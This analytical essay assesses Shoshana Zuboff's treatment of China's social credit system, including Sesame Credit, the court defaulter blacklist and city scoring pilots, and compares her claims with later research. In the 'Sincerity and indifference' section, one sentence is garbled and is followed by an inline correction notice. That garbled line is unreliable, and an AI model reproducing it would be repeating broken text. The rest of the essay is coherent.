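# Shoshana Zuboff on China's social credit system

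## What Zuboff argued about China in 2019

China's social credit system is the government's umbrella policy for recording and enforcing the "trustworthiness" of firms, people and public bodies. It consists of many separate schemes, including a court blacklist, regulators' files on companies and points programs in some cities. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has written about computers and power since the 1980s, when she studied how computers were changing the workplace. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argued that the large internet companies had created a new economic order and with it a new form of power. She saw the Chinese experiments as a glimpse of what a state might do with that power.

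Zuboff discusses China in one section, "The China Syndrome", in chapter 13 of a book that is mostly about American companies. The section relies on terms she develops in the surrounding chapters.

### The vocabulary

Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behavior for profit. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* traces it to Google in 2001. Until then, Google had used its search logs to improve the search engine, so users got better results in return for their data. When the dot-com crash made investors impatient, the company began to use the same logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff uses "behavioral surplus" to mean data about people that a company doesn't need to run its service but keeps to predict what they will do. Google's revenue rose from $86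 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. The paying customers were advertisers, who were in effect buying predictions of what users would do next.

Zuboff argues that competition pushed the companies from watching behavior to steering it, because a prediction is worth more the closer it comes to certainty, and the surest way to predict what someone will do is to influence it. She calls the result instrumentarian power, which shapes behavior from a distance through digital devices, without violence. Its holders need not care what anyone believes. In chapter 12 she lists its purposes as "modification, prediction, monetization, and control". Big Other is her name for the network of connected devices through which they observe and act.

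In chapter 14, Zuboff illustrates where she thinks this leads with a construction site that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described to developers in 2017. AI devices there recognize every worker and every tool, and a preset policy allows only credentialed employees to use a jackhammer. If anyone else approaches one, it sounds an alarm and disables itself, and people nearby come over to sort the matter out. Nobody has to negotiate or exercise judgment. Zuboff uses the term "instrumentarian society" for a society run this way, where computation replaces trust, politics and choice in order to make outcomes predictable.

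Zuboff thinks it is a mistake to describe Google and Facebook in Orwell's terms, as their critics often do. Totalitarian rulers wanted to control people's inner lives as well as their behavior, and they used terror to do it. Stalin, toasting a gathering of writers in 1932, called them engineers of the soul, and in *1984* the interrogator O'Brien wants to convert Winston before killing him. Zuboff's model for instrumentarian power is the behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community where planners engineer behavior so well that they don't need force. Skinner treated people as organisms that behave and disregarded what they made of their own lives.

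Zuboff calls the digital version of this attitude "radical indifference". "Our conformity is irrelevant to instrumentarianism's success," she writes in chapter 13, adding that there is no need for mass submission to social norms. Those who hold this new power need only be able to record, predict and adjust behavior. They seek certainty about behavior without violence, whereas totalitarian rulers sought to possess the person through terror.

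### The 2014 plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the national policy in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, released in June 2014. The outline covers government, commerce, social life and the courts. By 2020 the government meant to have basic laws in place, a credit-reporting system covering all of society, and working mechanisms to reward people who keep trust and punish those who break it. China Daily (2014) reported that individuals would get codes based on their identity card numbers so that different sectors could share records. In *Credit Will Speak*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Yin (2014) presented the plan as an answer to fake products, unsafe food and under-the-table deals. Much of the outline does address such problems, including unpaid wages and plagiarized dissertations, and civil servants were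 to have "sincerity dossiers". But the planners also called for credit records on every natural person in the country, and for a "sincerity culture" in which trustworthiness would join the "conscious norms of action among all the people".

### The argument of "The China Syndrome"

Just before the China section, Zuboff cites survey figures showing that 46 percent of Americans had high trust in other people in 1972, nearly 50 percent in 1985 and only 30 percent by 2014. She argues that where trust fails, institutions turn to machines for certainty, and that instrumentarian power spreads because it appears to solve a real problem. She then presents the social credit system as "one logical conclusion of this trend".

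Zuboff thinks China has its own version of the problem of distrust. She quotes the journalist Amy Hawkins, who wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 2017 that to be Chinese is "to live in a society of distrust", and she cites an empirical study from which she concludes that many Chinese trust only the people they know well. The usual explanation is rapid modernization and the shift to a partly capitalist economy. Zuboff adds that the Communist Party had dismantled the family, religion, civil society and free intellectual life, and with them the bonds on which trust rests. In her account of social credit, totalitarianism is therefore the cause of the distrust.

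The State Council largely agrees with Zuboff that Chinese society lacks trust. Its planners complained in 2014 that the general level of sincerity was low and that repeated bans had not stopped swindling, counterfeiting and tax evasion. Zuboff and the planners differ on the purpose of the social credit system. The planners said they wanted to "stimulate mutual trust in society", while Zuboff thinks the government means to "replace a broken society with certain outcomes". A merchant might ship genuine goods because he would lose his loans if he had a bad record, and his reliability could be seen as the beginning of trust or as a substitute for it. Zuboff treats it as a substitute without arguing against the planners' stated aim. Her endnotes to the section list journalism, commentary and some scholarship, but not the plan.

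Zuboff bases her description of the social credit system chiefly on a CNN article by Rogier Creemers, the China scholar who translated the government's plan for it, and a *Wired* feature by Mara Hvistendahl. In her account, the government will score individuals and firms on their conduct, including where they go, what they buy and whom they know, and will combine its own data with that of private businesses. Every citizen will have a file that officials can search by fingerprint, and rewards and punishments will follow automatically. Zuboff calls this "tuning, herding, and conditioning", meaning roughly that officials prompt people with cues, close off the alternatives and reinforce the conduct the state has chosen in advance. Her main examples are Sesame Credit, the private score that Alibaba's finance affiliate launched in 2015, and the courts' public blacklist of people who have failed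 to carry out a judgment.

Zuboff rejects the term "digital totalitarianism", which Western commentators had already applied to China's social credit system. She writes that the system is better understood as "the apotheosis of instrumentarian power", its highest form, because it draws on public and private data and is controlled by an authoritarian state. She distinguishes it from totalitarianism by its method of control. Debtors on the courts' blacklist are blocked from buying plane tickets rather than sent to a reeducation camp.

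Zuboff argues, though, that Beijing's goal differs from Silicon Valley's. Companies want certainty about behavior because they can sell it, while the Chinese leadership wants "guaranteed social rather than market outcomes" to "preempt instability", a phrase she borrows from a strategic studies expert. She calls the combination of the companies' capabilities with the state's a fusion.

Zuboff argues that China differs from the West mainly in who owns the means of predicting and steering behavior. In the United States and Europe, a few large companies own them and use them to earn revenue. A government that wants the same capability must work "with and through these firms", by pressure, persuasion or purchase. In China, Zuboff expects that the state "will run the show and own it" as a political project, for the sake of "its own perpetuation", and that officials will not have to bargain with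 anyone for access. She makes the same distinction in Chapter 14, where she argues that the surveillance capitalists' picture of society resembles that of China's political elite, but that their goal is a market.

Zuboff's claim that the state would own the whole apparatus was a forecast in 2019. Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang (2017), in *Central Planning, Local Experiments*, a study for the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that Chinese agencies clearly depended on private companies' know-how to build the system, and warned that rivalry between officials and firms could delay or derail it. That is closer to Zuboff's description of the West than to her description of China. She could answer that a ministry without engineers can still give a company orders, which puts it in a stronger position than an American agency that needs the company's goodwill. She also reports that China's central bank withdrew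 its support for private credit scores in 2017, and reads this as a step toward state control.

Zuboff hedges the forecast, writing that the government's vision "may be impossibly ambitious" because its algorithms would have to sort a constant stream of data from every part of life, down to the latest bus ticket, and act on 1.5 billion people. The project was still "fragmented across many pilots" in companies, cities and regions, so nobody had tested it at the intended scale. She adds that many experts believed a single system of such size and complexity would be difficult, if not impossible, to build.

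Zuboff includes China because she thinks the experiments show the logic of surveillance capitalism whatever the local politics, but she acknowledges reasons to leave it out of a book about the West. China is not a democracy, and its culture differs profoundly from Western culture. She cites the Syracuse University researcher Yang Wang for the view that Chinese culture places less value on privacy; the most common word for it, *yinsi*, did not appear in popular Chinese dictionaries until the mid-1990s. People had also lived for decades with the *dang'an*, a personal dossier that teachers, employers and party officials keep from childhood onward on hundreds of millions of urban residents, who have no right to see their files.

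These caveats are consistent with most of Zuboff's section, which is about the Chinese government's aims, because a government can have an aim and fail to achieve it. She calls the system "emergent" and says it offers a view of "one version of a future". The caveats fit less well with her opening pages, where she writes in the present tense that the system "tracks" good and bad behavior and automatically hands out rewards and punishments, although by her own later description no single system was doing that.

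Zuboff cites the dossier to explain why Chinese citizens accept social credit, but it also raises a different problem for her argument. Officials under Mao were already using paper files to record, honor and punish people, so they did not need to get the idea from Google. Social credit could be an old administrative habit with new equipment. If so, the internet companies matter much less than she supposes. The new equipment is still a real change, because a paper file in a personnel office cannot stop someone from buying a ticket at a machine.

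### Sincerity and indifference

China's social credit system is a hard test for Zuboff's concept of instrumentarian power. By her definition, those who hold such power do not care what people believe, but the State Council did. Its planners wanted an atmosphere in which "keeping trust is glorious and breaking trust is disgraceful", and they ordered education in sincerity for civil servants and students, publicity for model enterprises and public exposure for offenders. This moral instruction, backed by honor and shame, is closer to the engineering of souls than an advertising auction is. The system was also public, since a blacklist deters only people who have heard of it, whereas Zuboff writes that it is in the nature of instrumentarian power to "move in stealth".

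The best reply on Zuboff's behalf is that the planners repeatedly used "sincerity" to mean conduct, such as paying wages on time, posting true prices, reporting honest statistics, and not faking medicines. A mine owner who despises the safety rules but follows them has a clean record. A debtor who pays up so that he can fly again has done what the court wanted, whatever he thinks of the court. On this reading, the state preaches sincerity but enforces only recorded behavior. Zuboff can also point out that she described a fusion of an authoritarian state with techniques it has taken over. The preaching would then come from the state, and the indifference to people's motives from the techniques.

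As a defense of what she says about enforcement, this seems right to me-free ground: nothing in a payment record depends on belief.

(Correction: the sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As a defense of what she says about enforcement, the reply holds, since nothing in a payment record depends on belief.")

Zuboff called China's social credit system the "apotheosis" of instrumentarian power. That word is wrong if part of the program is moral education by a ruling party, because the holders of instrumentarian power have no use for moral education. The system is a mixture, and "totalitarianism", the label she rejected, fits some of it.

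Monetization poses a further difficulty because it is one of the four purposes in her definition. Risse (2023), in *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics*, likewise describes a power that makes behavior "predictable and thus monetizable". In chapter 13 Zuboff herself calls the new power's project of total certainty "unimaginable outside the logic of accumulation" of surveillance capitalism. A state that steers behavior for the sake of order falls outside that definition, unless she loosens it. In practice she does, by saying that the Chinese government intends to "commandeer" instrumentarian power, taking over a commercial power for its own ends. That is coherent, but her claim about China then holds only if the techniques in the Chinese schemes came from commercial surveillance. Sesame Credit is her strongest candidate for a scheme with that origin.

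## Sesame Credit, the score run by Alibaba's finance affiliate

Sesame Credit, known in China as Zhima, is a score from 350 to 950 shown in Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant Financial. Zuboff writes that it "doubles down on every aspect of surveillance capitalist operations". If she is right, at least one part of social credit grew out of the kind of business she describes in the West.

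In Zuboff's account, Sesame Credit produces a "holistic" rating of "character". Its algorithms rank people's purchases, their degrees, and the number and "quality" of their friends. High scorers can rent cars without a deposit, borrow on better terms, get visas faster and be showcased on dating apps. She writes that the system had more than 400 million users after two years, and that people on the courts' blacklist will see their scores enter an "inexorable downward spiral". Her endnotes cite Hvistendahl's *Wired* feature for the scoring, the perks and the spiral, and an article by the technology news site TechNode (2017) for the number of users.

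### What went into the score

In its launch announcement, Ant Financial listed five inputs, with weights that varied from user to user. Credit history covered card repayments and utility bills, fulfillment capacity covered account balances and the use of financial products, and personal characteristics covered details such as a user's home address and how long they had lived there. A bank might have known all of that, but it would not have known about the other two inputs. "Behavior and preference" covered the websites users visited and the kinds of goods they bought, and "interpersonal relationships" covered the "online characteristics" of users' friends and how users interacted with them.

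Ant's stated purpose was to score people who had never had a bank loan or a credit card but shopped online and paid their utility bills on time. It could draw on data from more than 300 million registered users of Alibaba's marketplaces. Using purchase records for scoring fits Zuboff's concept of behavioral surplus well, because Alibaba needs to know what someone bought to deliver it but doesn't need to keep that record as evidence of whether the buyer will return a rental car.

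The evidence that Ant graded character is weaker. In the launch announcement, Ant's chief operating officer used the word "holistic" for the decisions lenders would make with the score. The moral judgments come from a remark by Li Yingyun, Sesame's technology director, which *Credit Crunch* (Dawson, 2018) quotes from the business magazine Caixin. Li said that someone who played video games for ten hours a day "would be considered an idle person", while someone who often bought diapers was probably a parent and so more likely to be responsible. Li may have been describing the model or only illustrating how it might work. Shazeda Ahmed, a Berkeley researcher who co-wrote the MERICS study, collected similar statements from company representatives. In *China’s Social Credit System*, a 2017 interview with China Digital Times, she said that outsiders had no access to the algorithms.

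Friends were certainly an input, since Ant listed them. It is unclear whether a friend's own score counted, because "online characteristics" could mean many things. Zuboff first writes that "some believe" high-scoring friends can raise one's own rank, but when she discusses the blacklist, she quotes the friend effect without that hedge.

Ahmed's research supports Zuboff better than the diaper example does. Users on Chinese web forums told each other to raise their scores by shopping more with Alipay, and Ahmed suspected that the neglected story was about consumerism in a country of savers. She noticed that Chinese travelers could pay with the app in Singapore and Luxembourg, which gave high scorers faster visas. Forum gossip proves little about an algorithm, as Ahmed said. But a company that rewards people for spending through its own payment service is steering behavior for profit, which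 is what Zuboff means by surveillance capitalism.

### Who joined, and what a low score cost

The 400 million figure does not appear in TechNode's article, where Ahmed mentions only "hundreds of millions of users in just two years". Dawson gives 400 million as the number of registered Alipay users, so Zuboff may have counted everyone with the app.

Joining was officially voluntary, and Ant promised at the launch to collect data only with users' knowledge and consent. In January 2018, Alipay offered its users a report on their spending over the past year. Sixth Tone reported that users who missed the fine print on the landing page were agreeing to let Alipay see their Zhima scores. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Alipay had already ticked a box accepting the Zhima service agreement itself, so these users would have joined the scoring service without noticing. Ant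 apologized. The episode is a strong example of the practice Zuboff criticizes, in which companies take data first and explain later.

A low score had modest consequences. TechNode at first reported that low scorers might have trouble getting loans or refunds, then corrected the article to say that Sesame Credit had no punitive measures for them and that the score did not affect loans. The claim about loans may go too far. Dawson wrote five months later that a better score improved people's chances with peer-to-peer lenders, an unruly part of the market full of Ponzi schemes. Liu and Xu (2019), in *Sesame (Zhima) Score*, reported that Ant had announced an end to the score's use in finance because of central bank regulation, which suggests that it had been used there. The better loan terms in Zuboff's account were therefore probably real for a time. But the score's main use was to let people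 book a hotel, rent a car or borrow a bicycle without a deposit, and someone with a low score had to pay one.

### The central bank's pilot and its end

Until 2015 only the central bank, the People's Bank of China, had provided credit ratings on individuals. That January it chose eight companies to prepare their own services. Caixin's *Ant Financial Subsidiary Starts Offering Individual Credit Scores* (2015) reported that they had six months to prepare, after which the bank would decide on licenses based on their performance. None of them got a license, and in April 2017 Wan Cunzhi, the head of the bank's credit reporting bureau, said publicly that none of the eight met the standard.

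Zuboff suggests that the bank withdrew its support "perhaps because they were too successful, their concentrations of knowledge and power too great". She takes the episode as a sign that the government understood who holds power in such a system, and concludes, "Thus, fusion advances." The article she cites for the number of users offers some support for her guess. Ahmed told TechNode that the government probably hadn't expected Sesame Credit to become so large and so embedded in people's lives so soon.

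Ahmed also gave TechNode more ordinary reasons for the decision: weak privacy protection, excessive data collection and conflicts of interest. Ant lent money, processed payments and belonged to a retail group, so it had a motive to grade people by how much business they did with it. There were also doubts about whether the scores predicted anything. Dawson writes that the big companies did not share data with their rivals, so none of them could see all of a customer's finances. Users supplied some of the information themselves, and hackers offered to reset it for 400 yuan, about $60. One investigation found screenshots in which a person with no credit score was newly listed as having a BMW, two apartments and a Peking University degree. It's unclear how often this worked, and most customers in online forums reported little change in their scores.

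The bank's next steps fit these reasons better than Zuboff's. In 2018 it licensed a new credit bureau, Baihang Credit, owned 36 percent by an industry association the bank had helped set up and 8 percent by each of the eight companies. It licensed a second bureau, Pudao Credit, in 2020. The bureaus were meant to pool lending records so that lenders could see what an applicant already owed elsewhere. The bank left the Sesame score with Ant and pushed it out of lending, where it could do the most harm. If officials had wanted the score as a tool for steering behavior, they would more likely have taken it over.

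The central bank was also unlikely to want it. It supervises financial credit, while the National Development and Reform Commission oversees the broader evaluation of trustworthiness. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) notes that some central bank officials who had helped design the financial credit system questioned the theory the government used to extend "credit" to obedience to the law and personal honesty.

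Zuboff's broader expectation that the state would take control of companies' data has more support. The authorities ordered all online payment companies to route their transactions through a state-run clearing house by June 2018, which many observers saw as a loss for the companies that had been hoarding the data. Later, as part of a restructuring that regulators imposed on Ant, its consumer lending service began sending credit records to the central bank, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ant Group microcredit service Huabei feeds vast credit data*. These records cover payments and debts, which financial regulators have ordinary reasons to want. They are much less than "all the pipes from all the supply chains" that Zuboff expected the state to own, although the government could also use them for other purposes.

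### A debtor on the court list

Ant's most direct link to the state was through the courts. On July 24, 2015, the Supreme People's Court began sharing its information on judgment defaulters with Sesame Credit.

Xinhua's *Chinese courts use technology to tighten noose on debt defaulters* (2017) describes a man surnamed Jiang who was treated at a hospital in Songyang County, Zhejiang, in 2003. The hospital sued him over the unpaid bill of 2,951 yuan (about $444). Jiang had left the county and owned nothing there that the court could sell, and he ignored its order for a decade. Then the court gave his name to Sesame Credit, and his score fell sharply. He called a court official to say he had paid and wanted to be taken off the blacklist as soon as possible.

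A listing affected more than a debtor's score. According to China Daily's *Credibility system helps execution of court decisions* (2016), Sesame barred listed debtors from shopping on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, and from renting cars, booking hotels and buying plane or train tickets through its platforms. This is compatible with TechNode's correction, because these people lost access for being on the court's list, regardless of their scores. Sesame kept the mark on a debtor's record for five years after payment, though its effect gradually faded.

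Legally, a debtor in Jiang's position faced restrictions whether or not he had opened Alipay. The South China Morning Post's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs* lists bans on air travel, loans, credit cards and senior company posts. The default would also appear in his bank credit record, since the central bank's credit reports include court judgment defaults, so a bank could find out about it without Ant. Fortune (2019) reported that David Kong, a publisher who failed to repay about $240,000, was unable to borrow and was barred from flying because of the listing.

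Ant extended the court's sanction to everyday shopping, where it could reach a man who owed $444 and might never buy a plane ticket. The company was doing the state's work, and its staff's language reflected that. Chen Wenjin of Ant told Xinhua that people who kept their word deserved a reward and people who broke promises deserved punishment.

Xinhua reported that by the end of July 2017 Sesame Credit had helped the courts punish more than 1.21 million defaulters, of whom over 126,000, about one in ten, had paid. But nobody can say how many of them paid because of the app, since the Supreme Court had extended its travel bans to high-speed trains in the same month that it started sharing data with Sesame, and in early 2016 it was due to gain the power to freeze money in any debtor's bank account. Zuboff quotes an official who said in 2017 that 10 percent of the people on the court list had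 begun to pay. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, Sesame added little. In her dissertation, *State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System*, Ahmed similarly argues that courts and other government bodies worked with technology companies to present a "facade of good governance", and that they got "superficial returns".

The documented cases support only the first step of the downward spiral. Dawson describes a student named Zhao, whose Sesame score dropped overnight to the lowest possible rating after a court shared a list of defendants in debt cases. Her score could then fall no further if her friends deserted her. The slow recovery after payment also counts against Zuboff's word "inexorable".

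Data seems to have flowed mainly from the courts to the company. Ant told reporters that Sesame Credit monitored the Supreme Court's database without contributing to it, according to Dailymotion's *China to Debtors*. Fintech Nexus' *Zhima (Sesame) Credit Responds to FT Article* (2017) reported that the company also said in November 2017 that it gave no scores or underlying data to any third party, including the government, without the user's consent. Such assurances can be trusted only so far, since technology companies reportedly hand over data when the government asks, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes. But Zuboff's forecast requires a permanent feed of everyone's records, not just the release of one person's records on request.

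The state and the company were therefore fused in a sense, but more narrowly than Zuboff describes. The state supplied a list of names, and the company provided places to enforce it. To punish Jiang, officials did not need Ant's predictions, or the browsing histories and inferences about friends that interest Zuboff, because a debtor's name on a list is a matter of record.

### What remains of Sesame Credit

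After the central bank closed off lending, Ant built the score around its commercial partners. LittleSis' *Sesame Credit and Alipay have/had a generic relationship*, an entry in a database of corporate ties, reproduces a news report on the arrangement. Hundreds of companies gave Sesame some of their user data in return for predictions of how likely a given customer was to break a contract. High scorers could rent umbrellas, bicycles or apartments without a deposit. This trade in predictions is close to what Zuboff calls a behavioral futures market, and it is the part of her account that has held up best. Ahmed found that many users did not know they couldn't use the score to get a loan, and asked whether the company was manipulating them.

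The consultancy Oxford Analytica judged in *Social credit fears will taint China's Sesame Credit* (2019) that the growth that had impressed Zuboff had probably leveled off by February 2019, a month after her book came out. In the mid-2020s Sesame Credit is still an optional score inside Alipay. People use it mostly to avoid deposits and to pay for services after using them. It has not become a national citizen score, and the state has not taken it over.

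## Court blacklists and city scores, and how Western accounts described them

Zuboff's other main example is the courts' blacklist, the judgment defaulter list. She thinks it suggests what kind of society the fusion might produce, and she cites *The Economist*'s view that the list is the heart of the social credit system. But the Supreme People's Court set up the list in October 2013 to get people to obey judgments they had been ignoring. That was eight months before the State Council published its plan and more than a year before Ant launched Sesame Credit.

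### How the list works

To get on the list, a person has to lose in court and then fail to do what the court ordered. According to China Daily's *More than 170,000 defaulters banned from senior management positions in China* (2017), the people listed had hidden or transferred assets, or had evaded or resisted enforcement. Cao (2016) likewise wrote in *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* that the measures mainly target debtors who can pay but repeatedly refuse. Zuboff's phrase "anyone who has ever defied a court order" is broader, although the courts may apply their own standard loosely. Fortune reported that the publisher David Kong went on the list after his business collapsed, which sounds more like inability to pay than refusal.

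Most judgments concern money, but some require an apology. Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017) describes a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, who could not buy a plane ticket because a court had found his apology "insincere". His case fits poorly with Zuboff's claim that the holders of instrumentarian power are indifferent to what people mean, because the ban depended on the court's opinion of his remorse.

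The restrictions go well beyond flights and loans. According to the passage Zuboff quotes from *The Economist*, listed people may be unable to buy or build a house, send their children to expensive schools or win promotion in the army, and listed companies may be unable to issue shares or work on government projects. The courts also use public shame. Cao reported that by August 2016 anyone could look up the names and identity card numbers of nearly 5 million people. Groot adds in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares* that in some places public screens show debtors' faces when they are nearby, or people in the area get a phone notification.

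Airlines and railways enforce the travel ban by checking identity card and passport details, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). Defaulters must comply to get off the blacklist. In a 2023 case, a court told a borrower named Wei that his ban would last until he repaid his loans. China Daily's *Courts take action against noncompliant defaulters* reports that Wei then flew from Tibet to Sichuan on a ticket bought from a scalper, and the court fined him when it found out.

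### What Zuboff's figures show

Zuboff takes most of her figures from China Daily's *Court blacklist prevents millions from flying, taking high-speed trains* (2017). Between 2013 and February 2017, the list stopped debtors 6.15 million times from flying and 2.22 million times from buying high-speed train tickets. Some 71,000 defaulters missed out on executive posts, and one large bank refused them loans worth 6.97 billion yuan (about $1.01 billion).

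She copies these numbers correctly, including the word "times", which other writers have dropped. Groot says that about 23 million people had suffered such punishments by November 2019, but Xinhua had put the number of people on the list at 14.5 million that July. Fortune's totals for the end of 2018 were more than 17 million blocked flights and 5 million blocked train trips, together more than 22 million. Someone probably added up these blocked trips and reported the total as a number of people.

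The blocked tickets show that the ban worked at the point of sale, but not that it changed anyone's behavior. They also don't show how many people it affected, because Cao's earlier figures count attempts to buy, so a debtor who tried five times could be counted five times. The list had about 6.73 million names in February 2017, so the average was less than one refused flight per name.

Zuboff relies on an official's remark that 10 percent of the people on the court blacklist had "spontaneously" begun to repay. She comments that "economies of action were performing to plan", meaning that the system was succeeding in changing what people did. The court's data for the end of 2016 are close to the official's figure. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) reports that 580,000 people had complied by then, or about 9 percent of the names listed a few weeks later.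 By May 2018, 2.46 million had complied, about 23 percent of the 10.59 million names added since the list began. Her figure was soon out of date, and the later one supports her claim more strongly.

Nobody knows how many of these debtors would have paid without the list. Courts had other means of getting the money, and by the end of 2017 they had frozen more than 180 billion yuan ($27.7 billion) of defaulters' deposits, according to China Daily's *Chinese courts blacklist nearly 9.6 mln defaulters*. One sign of a wider deterrent effect is that defendants complied voluntarily with 57 percent of judgments in 2017, up from 45 percent in 2015, according to China Daily's *Top court vows more pressure on defaulters*. But the top court credited a range of measures, and it was reporting on its own success.

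### A court ruling as the trigger

Enforcement of the court blacklists looks like algorithmic behavior modification. A computer matches a debtor's identity number against a list and blocks the sale, so no clerk has to hear the debtor's explanation. Zuboff's example of a jackhammer that disables itself works in much the same way. The ban also removes alternatives until the debtor does what the authorities want, which is close to what she calls herding.

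The decision to punish, by contrast, follows a lawsuit, a ruling, and a court's finding that the loser did not comply. No algorithm predicted that Kong would default or inferred anything about his character. American states can suspend the driving licenses of parents who owe child support, and few people would call that behavior modification by algorithm, even if a computer does the checking. The Chinese penalties are broader and more humiliating, but they still punish a known breach, and the debtor knows how to get them lifted. If the defaulter list counts as instrumentarian power, so does any debt enforcement that uses a database, and the concept is no longer tied to surveillance capitalism.

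The list is also backed by more old-fashioned coercion than Zuboff suggests when she writes that no one is sent to a reeducation camp. A court official quoted in China Daily's *China's top court doubles down on strict rulings* said that 3,198 defaulters had received criminal punishments in 2022 for failing to carry out verdicts. That is a tiny fraction of the people listed, but debtors deciding whether to pay know that they risk criminal punishment as well as being barred from flights.

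### A city with 389 rules

The city scoring schemes are closer to the popular image of social credit. Zuboff mentions pilots in cities and regions but doesn't describe any. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one in *Trusting by Numbers* (2024), which Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarizes. The city, which they call Meritown to keep it anonymous, is a county-level city of one million people in northeast China. It is known as a national model, and its scheme tracks a wider range of behavior than any other in the country. The researchers analyzed its 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents. Between 2019 and 2022, they also observed three communities and did more than 100 interviews with residents and officials.

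Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is an A on a scale of eight grades from AAA to D. The regulation has 124 rules that reward behavior and 265 that punish it. For example, abusing a family member loses 50 points, and 300 hours of volunteer work earns 50. Another 71 "severe" offenses lower the grade directly, so a drunk-driving conviction takes someone from AAA to B. Residents with an AAA get benefits such as a discount on their heating bills, and those with a D face police monitoring. People can appeal their scores online.

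Existing laws and regulations already covered 66 percent of the offenses that cost points and 83 percent of the severe ones. The remaining offenses gave local officials power over conduct the law did not cover, and they used it flexibly. During the pandemic, they quickly added rules that deducted 10 points for not wearing a mask and awarded up to 100 for helping with disease control.

Political behavior makes up a quarter of the severe offenses, more than any other category, and 67 percent of the political offenses involve petitioning the local government. Residents can lose standing for petitioning even though it is legal in China and the state provides the channel for it. Local officials often discourage it because it makes them look bad. These penalties are the best evidence in the study for Zuboff's view that the state wants to "preempt instability".

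The methods fit Zuboff's account less well. Meritown gets its data from banks and agencies such as the traffic police, and village and neighborhood committee staff report everyday behavior such as how people dispose of their trash. This reliance on human observers differs from the digital monitoring Zuboff calls Big Other. The rules are often vague, and Liu and Rona-Tas conclude that the scores reflect the judgment and priorities of local officials. In Zuboff's account, an instrumentarian society would eliminate that discretion. The burden is also uneven. Rural residents are the target of 28 percent of the penalties and 6 percent of the reward opportunities, compared with 12 percent and 48 percent for urban residents. Government employees can earn more but face closer scrutiny, including penalties for playing cards at work.

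According to the Stanford summary, only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have such a system. Other local scores are narrower. In *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, Szwajnoch (2025) examines several of them, including a household score and a "personal ecology score" in the city of Lishui, and argues that their designers were trying to solve particular problems rather than build comprehensive surveillance.

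Surveys have found that the Chinese public likes social credit. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018. About 80 percent approved and only 1 percent disapproved. But most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, and only 7 percent said they belonged to one run by a local government. Many may therefore have been approving of commercial benefits, such as renting a bicycle without a deposit.

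Zuboff explains such acceptance by saying that Chinese people have lived with surveillance for decades. In a later experiment, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some of a group of 750 students about the repressive potential of social credit, and support fell significantly. Stressing its role in keeping social order did not raise support. If people accepted the system because they were used to being watched, a reminder of this should have made little difference. It seems instead that many didn't know what the government could do with the system.

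### The national score that never was

Western reports often described the defaulter list, Sesame Credit and the city schemes as parts of one system that would give every citizen a number. The Human Rights Watch article in The Wall Street Journal said the government would rate citizens on everything from shopping to online speech, and presented the court list as part of that scheme. Arena's *Cybernetic Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* described a "Citizen Score" that would help decide who could borrow. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, in the scholarly *Journal of Democracy*, likewise described a nationwide system intended to assess every Chinese citizen's conduct. Szwajnoch recalls that when hardly anyone had studied social credit, media companies were comparing it with an episode of *Black Mirror*.

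Specialists on China have objected to this for years. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs the website China Law Translate, has argued that reporters confused a private company's score with government blacklists that contain no score. Shazeda Ahmed was challenging the Western picture of "social credit as Big Brother" in her remark to China Digital Times about consumer spending. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, co-written by Vincent Brussee, found that a unified score for individuals was never part of the plan and that the government had concentrated on digital files recording whether people and firms comply with the law. Gavekal Dragonomics' *Social Credit And Digital Governance* (2020) likewise described a low-tech system that ran on government data and did not rate people by their friends.

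Zuboff didn't make the basic mistakes, since she knew that Sesame Credit was a private score and that the project was still fragmented.

Some of the corrections apply to her. She writes that Chinese citizens have accepted "social credit rankings", as if most of them had one from the government. Researchers have since found no national government scheme that scores individuals in the way she describes. She took that description from Rogier Creemers, but he later moved away from it. In a 2018 working paper, he concluded that social credit was more like a collection of initiatives with a shared logic than a single integrated machine. Her use of *The Economist* is also open to question. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, calls the magazine the most hyperbolic of the Western outlets. Szwajnoch finds that the travel bans belong only partly to the social credit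 system, so it is doubtful that the court list is the heart of that system.

### The case for worrying anyway

*From Datafication to Data State*, which draws on Zuboff's idea of human experience as raw material, makes the most developed argument that a fragmented system can still treat people unfairly. Under the policy of "combined punishments", when one authority blacklists someone, several authorities act against that person at once, so someone who commits a breach in one area can lose opportunities in others. Agencies mostly set the criteria among themselves in memoranda of understanding. By the end of 2020, only nine provincial-level legislatures had passed regulations on social credit. The national guidelines allow blacklisting for severely undermining "regular social order", a phrase that could cover a great deal.

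The article defines a "data state" as one that can monitor, evaluate and control its subjects through data so thoroughly that they have little room to defend their autonomy. It argues that China could become one if the government fully integrated financial credit, legal enforcement and the promotion of official values, and connected them to its other data projects. Officials in such a state would prefer to deal with a person's record rather than the person. The article also finds that state authorities have consistently dominated the social credit system, which supports Zuboff's prediction that the state would run it.

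The argument is weakest where it assumes that agencies can combine their data. MERICS found that they were still struggling to share it, and *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight 2025) also describes how messy it was to build data systems across large bureaucracies. But the complaint about due process doesn't depend on integration, since one court and one list were enough to take away Li Xiaolin's right to fly.

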